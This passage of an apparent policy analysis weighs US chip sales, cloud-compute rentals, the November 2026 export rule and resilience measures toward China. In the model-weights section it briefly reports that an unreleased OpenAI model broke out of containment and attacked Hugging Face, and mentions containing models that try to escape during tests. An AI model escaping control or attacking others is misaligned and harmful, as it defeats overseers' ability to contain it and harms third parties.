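BIS limits how many chips can be sold to China, but Beijing decides how many to import. As long as Chinese leaders worry most about depending on the United States, they will keep imports low, and the sales will bring Washington little money or influence. If they came to believe that AI research was about to speed up sharply, they would care much less about dependence and might allow in every chip they could get. China would therefore buy the most in a superweapon world, where the United States would least want to sell. BIS could stop issuing licenses, but that would help only if it noticed the change before China had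 stocked up.

If advanced AI is a general-purpose technology, extra training chips do less harm, and the United States earns some revenue from selling them. It would benefit more if Chinese companies ran everyday services on American hardware for decades, but Beijing has discouraged this. So far, the H200 policy has therefore brought small benefits and probably done little harm. It looks like the leaky compromise from the payoff table, except that China's restraint has limited the damage.

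The case for sales would improve if Beijing dropped its purchase requirements, companies moved inference to H200s, and Huawei's orders fell as a result. It would also improve if Chinese factories could mass-produce chips as good as the H200, because refusing to sell would then deny China very little. Signs that AI systems were sharply accelerating AI research, or a sudden release of the Hong Kong stockpile, would count heavily against further sales.

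BIS could reduce the risk by licensing small batches of chips every few months instead of granting allowances of 100,000. China would then have fewer chips on hand if the evidence changed, but it would also have even less reason to rely on American supply.

### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Congress is close to putting some of these limits into law. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the act and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

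On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three measures to the final bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the sponsors then needed no further approval from congressional leaders. As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text, and the measures were not yet law. Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the previous year's defense bill.

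The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS could still license H200s case by case, but Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for advanced chips below the Blackwell class. That would make sales harder to restart but no harder to stop, which is sensible because nobody can recall the chips once they are sold. The Blackwell ban's time limit would give Congress a reason to review the evidence, but the ban could expire just as the chips became most dangerous to sell.

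The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. This could help officials find diverted chips, but a chip's location does not show how its owner is using it.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. The H200 sales were supposed to weaken China's motive for making its own chips, whereas restricting the machines would weaken its ability to make them and could leave it more dependent on any chips the United States agreed to sell. Partners would bear part of the cost, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

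## Renting computing power to a rival instead of selling it chips

When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese company, the United States has no way to get it back. The company can also rent time on the same kind of chip in someone else's data center, sending its programs and data over a network and receiving the results. Under this arrangement, called remote compute access, the owner keeps the hardware and can ask who the customer is, measure how many chips it uses and stop the service within minutes.

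Suppose a rival obtains chips with a useful life of five years, and after one year officials see signs that AI is becoming a superweapon. If the rival bought the chips, it can use them for four more years, but if it rented them, the owner can cut off its access. Renting therefore looks like a better hedge than selling, provided that nothing the rival did in the first year causes lasting harm.

### What a cutoff can take back

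Three people cited in OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* said the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said the data center was in Thailand. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and anyone can download it, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 40 minutes. Closing the Thai data center now would slow Moonshot's next model, but people could still download and use K3.

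Stopping a training run halfway doesn't erase the work either. Developers regularly save partly trained weights, so a customer that has copied them elsewhere can continue training wherever it finds enough chips.

How much a cutoff takes back depends on what the customer was renting.

| Service | What the customer gets | What the owner can easily see | What the customer keeps after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
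| Raw compute | Control of rented servers | Number of chips, hours, power use and network traffic | Anything it copied out, including trained weights |
| Managed platform | Tools for training or adapting models on the owner's system | The same, plus details of each job | Trained weights, if the owner allows downloads |
| Hosted model | Answers from a model that the owner runs | Questions and answers | The answers, which can help train another model |

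A customer can do a large training run with either of the first two services. The run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and produces weights the customer can take away. A finished model needs chips for as long as it is in use, so cutting off access stops it immediately unless the customer has chips elsewhere.

In a superweapon world, it matters how many copies of a frontier model a rival can run. A rival that had trained one on rented chips would keep the weights after a cutoff, but it could run far fewer copies if most of its computing power was abroad. A cutoff would achieve much less if the rival rented chips for training and ran its models at home. Beijing has been pushing Chinese companies toward this arrangement by steering inference to Chinese processors.

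### How much China rents

Chinese labs moved more of their training to Southeast Asia after Washington tightened controls on the H20 chip in April 2025, according to sources cited by TechSpot. The labs lease computing power from non-Chinese operators. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for customers who want the best hardware without breaking American rules.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a May article for the Carnegie Endowment, gives examples of Chinese companies renting computing power. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia for financial and scientific AI. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip, through a Japanese cloud company. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to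 seven years. All of this was legal when Tan wrote.

Nobody knows how much US computing power China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would give the same performance.

King calculates the upper figure by subtraction. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Excluding computing reserved for American frontier labs lowers this to 11 million, and further adjustments lower it to about 9 million. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because China could reach it only by renting everything on the market.

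The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. That amount is about 7% of the computing power available for rent, yet King calculates that it could raise China's AI computing power by over 60%. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk simulated the uncertainties and estimated about 1 million H100-equivalents, an increase of at least 80%.

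These percentages depend heavily on how much computing power China already has. If 670,000 is about 60% of that base, the base is about 1.1 million. That is close to what China had bought legally or made itself through 2025, judging by the figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in another 660,000, and adding those to King's base would cut the increase from rentals to about 38%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand to estimate a base of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would make the increase smaller still.

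The rough formula used earlier for the American lead implies that a 60% increase in computing power would gain China about four months, and a 38% increase two to three months. Either is a large part of Epoch AI's seven-month average gap. The formula probably understates how much rentals help the best Chinese labs, because they can rent thousands of the newest chips in one place.

### Substitute or loophole

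Defenders of renting see it as a way to keep Chinese customers without giving them the chips. Tan lists several arguments for renting, including that the United States earns revenue and market share and can still restrict access later if Chinese AI becomes more threatening. Tan warns that the United States can "pull this lever only once", so restricting access early would give up future leverage for a small gain and give Beijing another reason to build its own chips.

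Renting may also help the United States gather intelligence. American cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to do so, and American surveillance law lets the government collect information from them about foreigners abroad. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers in other countries for this reason. The intelligence benefit is therefore probably weakest where China rents most.

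Critics reply that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but let a Chinese company use it over the internet. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the main bill on cloud rentals, calls them the "weakest link" in the export controls. A Chinese company that can rent Blackwells also has less reason to accept the conditions on H200 sales.

The two sides also disagree about scale. Tan reports the argument that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is right for the largest models of 2026. But 2,300 Blackwells are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights, in about a year and a half. A start-up with that much computing power could still do harm, even though it can't match OpenAI.

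The case for renting as a hedge relies on powers that the US government didn't have. Before November 2026, no American rule required a data center in Thailand or Indonesia to find out whether a customer was Chinese, report a large training run or obey an order to stop one. Operators could have done these things, but their long contracts and paying customers gave them reason not to. China therefore had access with hardly any conditions, and critics were right to call it a loophole, but that doesn't show that renting under enforceable conditions would be a bad policy.

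### The dispute over authority

American export law applies to goods, software and technology, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the use of a computer. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that providing cloud computing capacity was outside its regulations. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

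CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, looked for a way around this in 2023. It considered either blocking every user in China from advanced chips in the cloud or blocking only particular users and uses. For the first goal, the only legal tool it found in existing regulations was a set of controls on "U.S. persons". These restrict American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and anyone in the United States from knowingly supporting certain activities.

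CSET examined how a data center's owner and location affect whether the U.S. can control its services. If Alibaba ran a data center in Virginia, the company there would count as a U.S. person. BIS could arguably stop it from serving China if people at the site arranged the sale or knew who was using the chips. A separately established foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company would not count as a U.S. person, though its American employees would. A foreign cloud company could therefore avoid the control by keeping Americans off its China sales team.

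CSET advised against a blanket control on such rentals. American companies would bear most of the cost, and cloud companies were not required to find out where their customers were. Chinese users could also rent large numbers of weaker chips that the rules didn't cover.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access, but BIS would still have to write the restrictions. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and the House has since passed a revised one. The House and Senate texts differ on which services they cover, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

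The Senate text covers only raw compute. A Chinese lab could avoid it by training the same model on a managed platform, so IAPS wants the text to cover those platforms too. The House definition seems broad enough to include hosted software, which would let BIS control access to American models as well as chips.

The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter referred to sending a model out of the country, and IAPS says it was unclear whether this included letting a foreigner use the model remotely. Anthropic shut off access as a precaution.

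The IAPS position is sensible for hedging. A rival can use raw compute or a managed platform to produce weights that nobody can recall, while a hosted model stays with its owner. A law that treated all three alike would discourage hosted models, which are the easiest to withdraw. But hosted models need some limits to prevent distillation.

### How the November 2026 rule works

Without waiting for Congress, BIS placed the control on the chips in its rule of November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or reexports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply significant computing power to certain companies. The rule also dropped the Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for five countries.

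Those companies are the ones headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is by far the most important of these countries, and a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. BIS includes indirect access, so an operator can't avoid the rule by renting to a middleman who rents to Alibaba. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't defend itself by refusing to ask.

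The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s (at about 15,800 TPP each) or about 330 B200s. This is less than half of what a middle-tier buyer could have imported each year without a license under the Diffusion Rule. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's contract in Japan covers about 45 times the threshold.

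BIS also adds up computing across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator ran two buildings in Johor as one system and gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s in each, the combined total would be over the limit.

BIS's introduction to the rule does not make clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to customers combined, because it refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese companies could use 7,600 H100s in one data center without a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider commenting on both the threshold and how customers are counted toward it. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

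The rule still applies to a chip after its sale. If a data center bought chips to serve local banks and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a license. This is true even if the chips haven't moved and the current owner had no part in the original sale. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the license requirement.

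Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat works best against an operator that plans to buy more American chips.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for each user. BIS considers them less dangerous, but they can run on the same chips as language models. A social media company could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and use them to train a chatbot when traffic was low. An operator that relied on the exception would need a way to check what the chips were being used for.

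The license requirement also applies to American-owned companies. Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but it would need one to rent Alibaba more than the threshold amount of computing power.

Data centers inside the United States are a bigger gap. BIS described its aim as preventing circumvention through data centers "in third countries". The rule refers to data centers "wherever located", but a sale of chips between two American companies for use in Virginia is not normally an export. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority there too.

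This gap may be less harmful than it sounds. American courts have jurisdiction over a data center in Virginia, and the government can monitor it more easily than one in Thailand. If the United States wants to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the best place to do it is on its own territory.

The legal dispute isn't over either. Wiley thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but doesn't fully overturn it. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data center deployments contestable. If BIS says an operator broke the law by serving Chinese customers before November, the operator can cite 17 years of official advice that renting was not an export.

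### What fits below the threshold

A customer with 760 H100s can do useful work but can't compete at the frontier. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A customer with 760 H100s could train smaller models. DeepSeek trained V3, its leading model of late 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The H800 is an export version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. The training run took about two months, and the customer could repeat it in about five.

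Running finished models is easier than training them. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so five servers can hold K3 at one byte per parameter. A data center with 760 H100s has 95 such servers, enough for 19 copies, and each copy can serve many users at once. A Chinese company could also use the chips to adapt open models or test new training methods.

The threshold blocks large training runs in any one place and leaves ordinary commercial use alone, which is roughly what a hedge should do. But it limits only how many chips a customer has at one time, not how long the customer keeps them, how many other data centers it uses, or how much better its algorithms become. If algorithms become four times as efficient each year, in a year the same 760 chips will do the work of about 3,000 today.

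### An end to renting, or a licensed version of it

On paper, the rule keeps the middle option open. Small rentals still need no permission, and BIS says it will review applications for large ones case by case.

In practice, requiring BIS approval may end most large rentals. BIS says the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, so an operator has little reason to expect approval for a training cluster. Applying takes time, and a refusal could leave hundreds of expensive chips idle. Some operators will probably drop their Chinese customers before BIS decides anything. The first approvals and refusals, which may come before the February deadline, will be better evidence of how strictly BIS applies the restrictions than their wording is.

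The rule also treats renting more like selling, as BIS intended. A Chinese company can apply to buy tens of thousands of H200s or to rent more than 760 of them abroad, and BIS reviews either request case by case. Reviewing both the same way makes sense if all that matters is how much computing power China gets today. But a government that wants to be able to change its mind should approve renting an H200 more readily than selling one, because it can later stop only the rental. Blackwells are a harder case, since renting them would give a Chinese lab access to more advanced chips than it could buy.

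### Early effects

The rule could slow Moonshot's model releases. The company usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

How this would affect the American lead depends on how much each model improves on the last. If each release is as big an improvement as before, doubling the interval between releases would halve Moonshot's pace, and a company seven months behind would be about 13 months behind a year later. If Moonshot uses the longer interval to make bigger improvements, its newest model would be only about three months older on average than before.

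These are expectations from unnamed sources, and a company seeking more chips has reason to stress how badly it needs them. Existing services can also continue until February, so the rule has hardly been tested. American labs are also clamping down on distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the chip limits and the distillation limits. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the loss of rented chips.

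Still, Moonshot's estimate fits other evidence that rented computing matters. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an analyst concludes from K3 that China is keeping its lag to six to eight months only by relying more on American technology. This makes a cutoff more powerful now, but it also gives China a stronger reason to end that reliance.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. When Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and the two sides suspended both measures for a year. According to Tan, China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend. A similar response could hurt the United States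 more than a few months of delay would help it.

### What a workable scheme would need

Operators first have to identify their customers by finding out who ultimately owns each company, checking whether it rents on someone else's behalf, and repeating the check when its use grows. Tan suggests starting with companies already on the US trade blacklist and auditing other renters once they use more than a set amount of computing.

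Most of the work of checking customers would fall on operators, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware. A shell company in Singapore can hide a Chinese parent, and a virtual private network can make its engineers in Shanghai appear to be somewhere else. A start-up can also move its headquarters out of China and keep its engineers there. No check will catch every case, but a customer that needs 10,000 chips will find it harder to hide who it is, since few companies can explain where they got that much money.

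BIS could also require a license only above a higher threshold, perhaps 5,000 H100s, and keep 12 million TPP as the point at which an operator must identify and report a customer. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed, nearly 40 times the current threshold of 12 million TPP. The change would let BIS concentrate on the largest clusters and burden fewer honest customers, but Chinese labs could train more models of V3's size without permission.

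The license should distinguish between uses. A translation service could have a generous allowance that the operator renews automatically, while a large training run would need approval before it started, because it may be too late to act afterwards. The operator could also limit outgoing traffic so that large files of model weights can't be copied out unnoticed. Few Chinese labs would train their best model on those terms, but many companies might accept them for customer service or drug research.

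A lab could get around such limits by splitting the work. It could rent 750 H100s from each of 39 unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at each one, since the rule on linked data centers doesn't clearly cover separate businesses. Training one model across all of them would be slow and difficult, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running thousands of copies of a finished model would be much easier, since the copies hardly need to communicate. The rule is therefore weaker against the large automated research effort that people fear if advanced AI is a superweapon than against the training run that comes before it. Regulators would have to compare reports from different operators to notice that a lab was splitting its work.

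ChinaTalk complains that judgments about the American lead rest on "hunches" because the government can't currently see what cloud companies rent out. Regular reports from these companies on their large customers would help, even if the Bureau of Industry and Security never refused a license.

Operators can learn a lot about how a customer uses rented chips without reading the customer's data. In a typical training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange huge amounts of data, while demand for a public chatbot varies with the time of day. A determined customer can disguise these patterns, but only by wasting some of the computing it pays for. Closer inspection would catch more evasion, but it would also expose trade secrets and personal data. A hospital in Jakarta might reasonably refuse to open its records to comply with an American rule. If inspection applied to everyone,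 some operators would choose Chinese chips once they could get enough of them.

The last requirement is that the cutoff works. An operator that borrowed money to build for a Chinese customer with a seven-year contract will resist ending the service, and its government may support it. Contracts would need to allow immediate suspension without penalty, and licenses would need to expire every few months unless BIS renewed them. Officials would also need to decide in advance what would trigger a suspension. Otherwise, they might argue about the evidence for two months while the customer finished its training run and copied out the weights.

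## Protective measures meant to pay off in either world

Selling and renting chips are hedges that depend on which customers the United States supplies and what they then do. A government can also prepare at home, without needing promises from customers, by making its data centers, power grids and hospitals harder to attack and quicker to repair. Policy writers call this resilience.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. They argue that experts disagree too deeply about AI for a government to bet on one forecast, and that resilience limits the damage whichever forecast turns out to be wrong. They are much warier of keeping powerful models in a few hands, because that could create single points of failure. Researchers at RAND, who worry more about war between great powers, make a similar recommendation.

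### Riding out the arrival of advanced AI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that governments that expect advanced AI to be a superweapon will race recklessly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) or attack a rival that is ahead. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most important tasks. Under the Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review, the plan includes two new agencies, one to speed up the response to new threats and one to watch foreign AI development.

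A state that can "ride out" a nuclear first strike has enough weapons left to retaliate, so its enemy gains little by striking first. Both superpowers hid missiles in submarines during the Cold War for this purpose, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, credits this ability with keeping the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats of sabotage to restrain AI projects. Mazarr thinks they draw the wrong lesson from nuclear deterrence, which worked by making a first strike pointless. He proposes combining resilience with a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

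In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller explains how protection deters an attack. His reasoning fits a formula in which a rival has reason to attack when p × G is greater than C. Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the rival's gain from success, and C is what the rival would lose by attacking. Hardened sites and spare capacity lower p, threats of retaliation raise C, and reassurance lowers G.

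Suppose G is 100 and C is 30, so an attack makes sense if its chance of success is above 30%. Protection that cuts the chance from 50% to 20% would deter it. But if the rival can use a deniable cyberattack that lowers C to 5, the threshold falls to 5%, and an attack with a 20% chance of success still makes sense. Mueller acknowledges that this kind of deterrence works poorly when C is low. Protection may not deter hackers, so it has to limit the damage they can do.

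Resilience should also weaken the motive to race, since a state that can cope with coming second has less reason to fear it. But American resilience mainly reduces American fears, because it does not protect China from American AI. Chinese leaders who fear falling behind would have as much reason to race as before. In the Cold War, both superpowers had secure nuclear forces. The equivalent for AI would require China to protect itself too, and the United States to accept that.

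### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for protective measures that doesn't depend on anyone attacking. He expects accidents to become routine as companies connect AI agents to supply chains, bank accounts and power grids. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways their designers never imagined. A country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the damage, so a country that handles accidents well could overtake one that got the technology first.

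Jackson describes four futures, ranging from one in which accidents cancel only a little of AI's benefit to one in which the damage far exceeds it. He shows that in the middle two, where benefits and costs are close, a latecomer whose costs are 5% lower eventually overtakes the leader.

How long a latecomer takes to catch up depends on how much harm AI causes. Suppose AI brings each country 100 points of benefit a year and does the leader 90 points of harm. The leader gains 10 points a year and the latecomer 14.5, so a latecomer that starts three years behind catches up in the tenth year. If AI does the leader only 50 points of harm a year, catching up takes 63 years, by which time much else will have changed. The argument is therefore strong if AI causes almost as much harm as good, but it weakens if accidents stay small. Jackson also sets aside futures in which the first mover gains a massive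 and durable advantage, so his argument applies to the general-purpose technology world.

### No regret and low regret

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal AI strategies for the United States and ends with several "no-regret" steps as the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy. Such steps are attractive because a government can start on them before it settles the larger argument.

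Strictly speaking, a measure is no-regret if no other use of the same money would have done better in any world. Suppose a program costs 10 points and is worth 200 in a superweapon world and 12 in a general-purpose technology world. Its benefits exceed its cost in both. But if spending the same 10 points on schools would be worth 15 in either world, the program has a regret of 3 in the general-purpose technology world. Hardly anything is no-regret by this standard, so "low-regret" is usually more accurate.

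The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used that term in August 2026 for its proposals on preparing for AI that does its own research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), each measure is supposed to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
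- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
- It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It doesn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion is that a measure pays off in either world, and not every measure on the list easily meets it. Fist and colleagues include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, among them the MATCH Act, because they think the United States could extend its lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. That would be valuable if a lead is decisive. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the controls would still cost allied toolmakers sales in China and give Beijing another reason to retaliate. The recommendations on security, disease and electricity meet the criterion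 more clearly.

### Three measures in both worlds

The cost figures below come from Fist and colleagues, who take the data center estimates from RAND. The figures cover particular projects, so each measure would cost at least the amount given.

| Measure | Superweapon world | General-purpose technology world | Published costs | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Keeps a rival from copying the leading model | Protects trade secrets for some months | $37–50 million for a pilot secure data center; $277–345 million for a larger one | AI and chip companies, partly by donating hardware, and the government |
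| Cyber and biological defense | Makes a crippling attack less likely to succeed | Reduces crime, outages and natural outbreaks | $80 million a year for a pathogen warning system | Mostly taxpayers, with some costs to software and DNA companies |
| Domestic energy and skills | Powers more chips, but slowly | Supports adoption and growth | $15–25 billion over five years for a grid fund | Data center developers; taxpayers for training |

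**Model weights.** Fist and colleagues think that well-resourced state hackers can already steal the weights of leading models and that AI companies can't stop them. A theft could erase an eight-month lead overnight, although the thief would still need chips to run many copies. The proposed data centers would meet the top two levels on RAND's five-level security scale. They would also help contain models that try to escape during tests. This is useful in either world, since an unreleased OpenAI model has already broken out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

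The published costs are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Jackson says Americans invest in advanced AI each year. But they cover data centers that run finished models, and securing the much larger sites that train them would cost more. Strict security also slows researchers down and makes it harder to place the newest models in partners' data centers. A company could limit these problems by reserving its strongest protection for its newest models, since rivals are likely to match the older ones within a year.

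**Cyber and biological defense.** In August 2026, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organizations to have models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare. They want the government to give critical infrastructure defenders free computing power and AI tools to repair flaws in open-source software. They also want AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

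Biology is harder because AI helps the attacker more. Attackers mainly need knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, vaccines and protective equipment. Whether AI gives novices much practical help is still disputed, and tests up to mid-2025 found no significant effect. The pandemic warning system would be worth building even if AI never helps novices much. If a severe pandemic costs the country $1 trillion, a system costing $80 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one every 12,500 years.

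Getting companies to pay their share is the harder problem. Jackson recalls that after the September 11 attacks, researchers worried that firms would spend too little on protection because a careless supplier or neighbor could still cause them serious harm. A hospital that secures its own network faces the same risk if it shares data with a clinic that hasn't. This shared risk is a good reason for public funding or common rules.

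**Energy.** Data centers could use 9 to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% in 2024, according to a projection that Fist and colleagues cite. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. If AI research speeds up sharply in 2028, a line begun today will open too late to matter. If AI advances more slowly, the line will also be useful to factories and homes, unless it leads to the site of a data center that was never built. Fist and colleagues would have developers pay into an insurance pool so that other customers don't bear that loss. They would also give communities near the sites legally guaranteed benefits in return for the burdens they bear.

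Investing in skills is even more clearly a bet that AI will be a general-purpose technology. Ding argues that countries spread a new technology faster when they train many ordinary engineers to use it, and such training takes years. Jackson adds that helping displaced workers could prevent unrest that would delay adoption.

### Where the regrets come from

The anonymous review doubts that Rideout is "relatively low-cost", as its proponents describe it, because it would require new agencies, duplicate facilities and engineers diverted from other work. Mueller had already conceded part of this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A government pays for protection up front, whereas threats of retaliation can rely on armed forces it already has. Partial protection may also be worth little, since an attacker can target any remaining weak point. Private companies may resist measures that make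 them less efficient.

Jackson answers that many resilience measures concern how people use AI and needn't slow its development, and that many would help in other emergencies. This is convincing for disease surveillance or for keeping a way to run a power grid manually, but less so for backup data centers, which are expensive and have few other uses.

Protection can also alarm a rival. *Analytical Evaluation Report* suggests that Beijing might see hardened American sites as preparation for a technological breakout. In the earlier example, protection cut an attack's chance of success to 20%, below the 30% threshold that makes an attack worthwhile. If the same construction convinces China that the United States is seeking a monopoly, and G rises from 100 to 200, the threshold falls to 15% and an attack becomes worthwhile again. China would also have a reason to strike before the work was finished.

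Mueller replies that most protective measures add little offensive power, so they should worry a rival less than new missiles would. He admits that a state can't maximize both protection and the vulnerability that might reassure its rival. The danger varies greatly between measures. American wastewater testing is unlikely to worry Beijing, but a bombproof site for training frontier models could look to China like a way to remove its last means of stopping an American superweapon.

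The most serious doubt is whether resilience would be enough if advanced AI is a superweapon. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defenses and disables an enemy's command systems. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that states have kept their nuclear deterrents secure because technology moved slowly enough for them to adapt. Had the United States fielded long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. AI that automates weapons research could create a similar gap in months.

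Mazarr answers that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will offer total dominance. People who fear a superweapon dispute exactly this forecast. The political scientist James Fearon gives a stronger reply in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state planning to disarm a nuclear power could never rehearse the attack, and its target could use decoys, move its launchers at random, cut its weapons off from computer networks or smuggle bombs in by sea. Even a very capable AI therefore could not give its owner much confidence of escaping retaliation.

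Fearon's argument applies well to conquest but less well to a cyberattack that blacks out several cities and leaves no clear culprit, because few leaders would risk nuclear war over one. A country that can restore its electricity in two days has less need to threaten nuclear retaliation. If Fearon and Mazarr are both wrong and a rival gets a weapon that defeats every deterrent, backup generators won't protect the country, and it would have been better to keep the rival from getting the weapon first.

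Resilience is therefore a poor substitute for a chip policy, but it can change which policy is best by making it safer to share chips freely. Suppose it raises the superweapon-world payoffs in the original table by 30 points for open diffusion (which leaves the country most exposed), 10 for conditional access and 5 for denial. Open diffusion is then best if the chance of a superweapon is below 33%, up from 23%, and denial is best only above 70%, up from 64%.

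## Buying information before committing

Resilience limits the damage when a government misjudges advanced AI. A government can also reduce the chance of misjudging it by funding research, intelligence and rehearsal, and the earlier payoff table shows roughly how much that is worth.

### What knowing would be worth

The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning a fact before choosing. This example uses the original payoffs and a 40% chance of a superweapon world.

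If denial and open diffusion are the only choices, denial has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56, and open diffusion has one of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 90 = 58. Without more information, a government would choose open diffusion. If it could learn which world it was in before choosing, it would choose denial in the superweapon world, for 80, and open diffusion in the general-purpose world, for 90. Its expected payoff would then be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 90 = 86, so perfect information is worth 86 − 58 = 28 points.

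If conditional access is also an option, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 69. The informed government still expects 86, because conditional access isn't the best choice in either world. But the uninformed government now expects 69 instead of 58, so perfect information is worth only 17. A good hedge lowers the value of information because it raises the payoff the government can expect without it. If conditional access leaks and scores only 30 and 65, its expected payoff falls to 51, so the government goes back to open diffusion and perfect information is worth 28 again.

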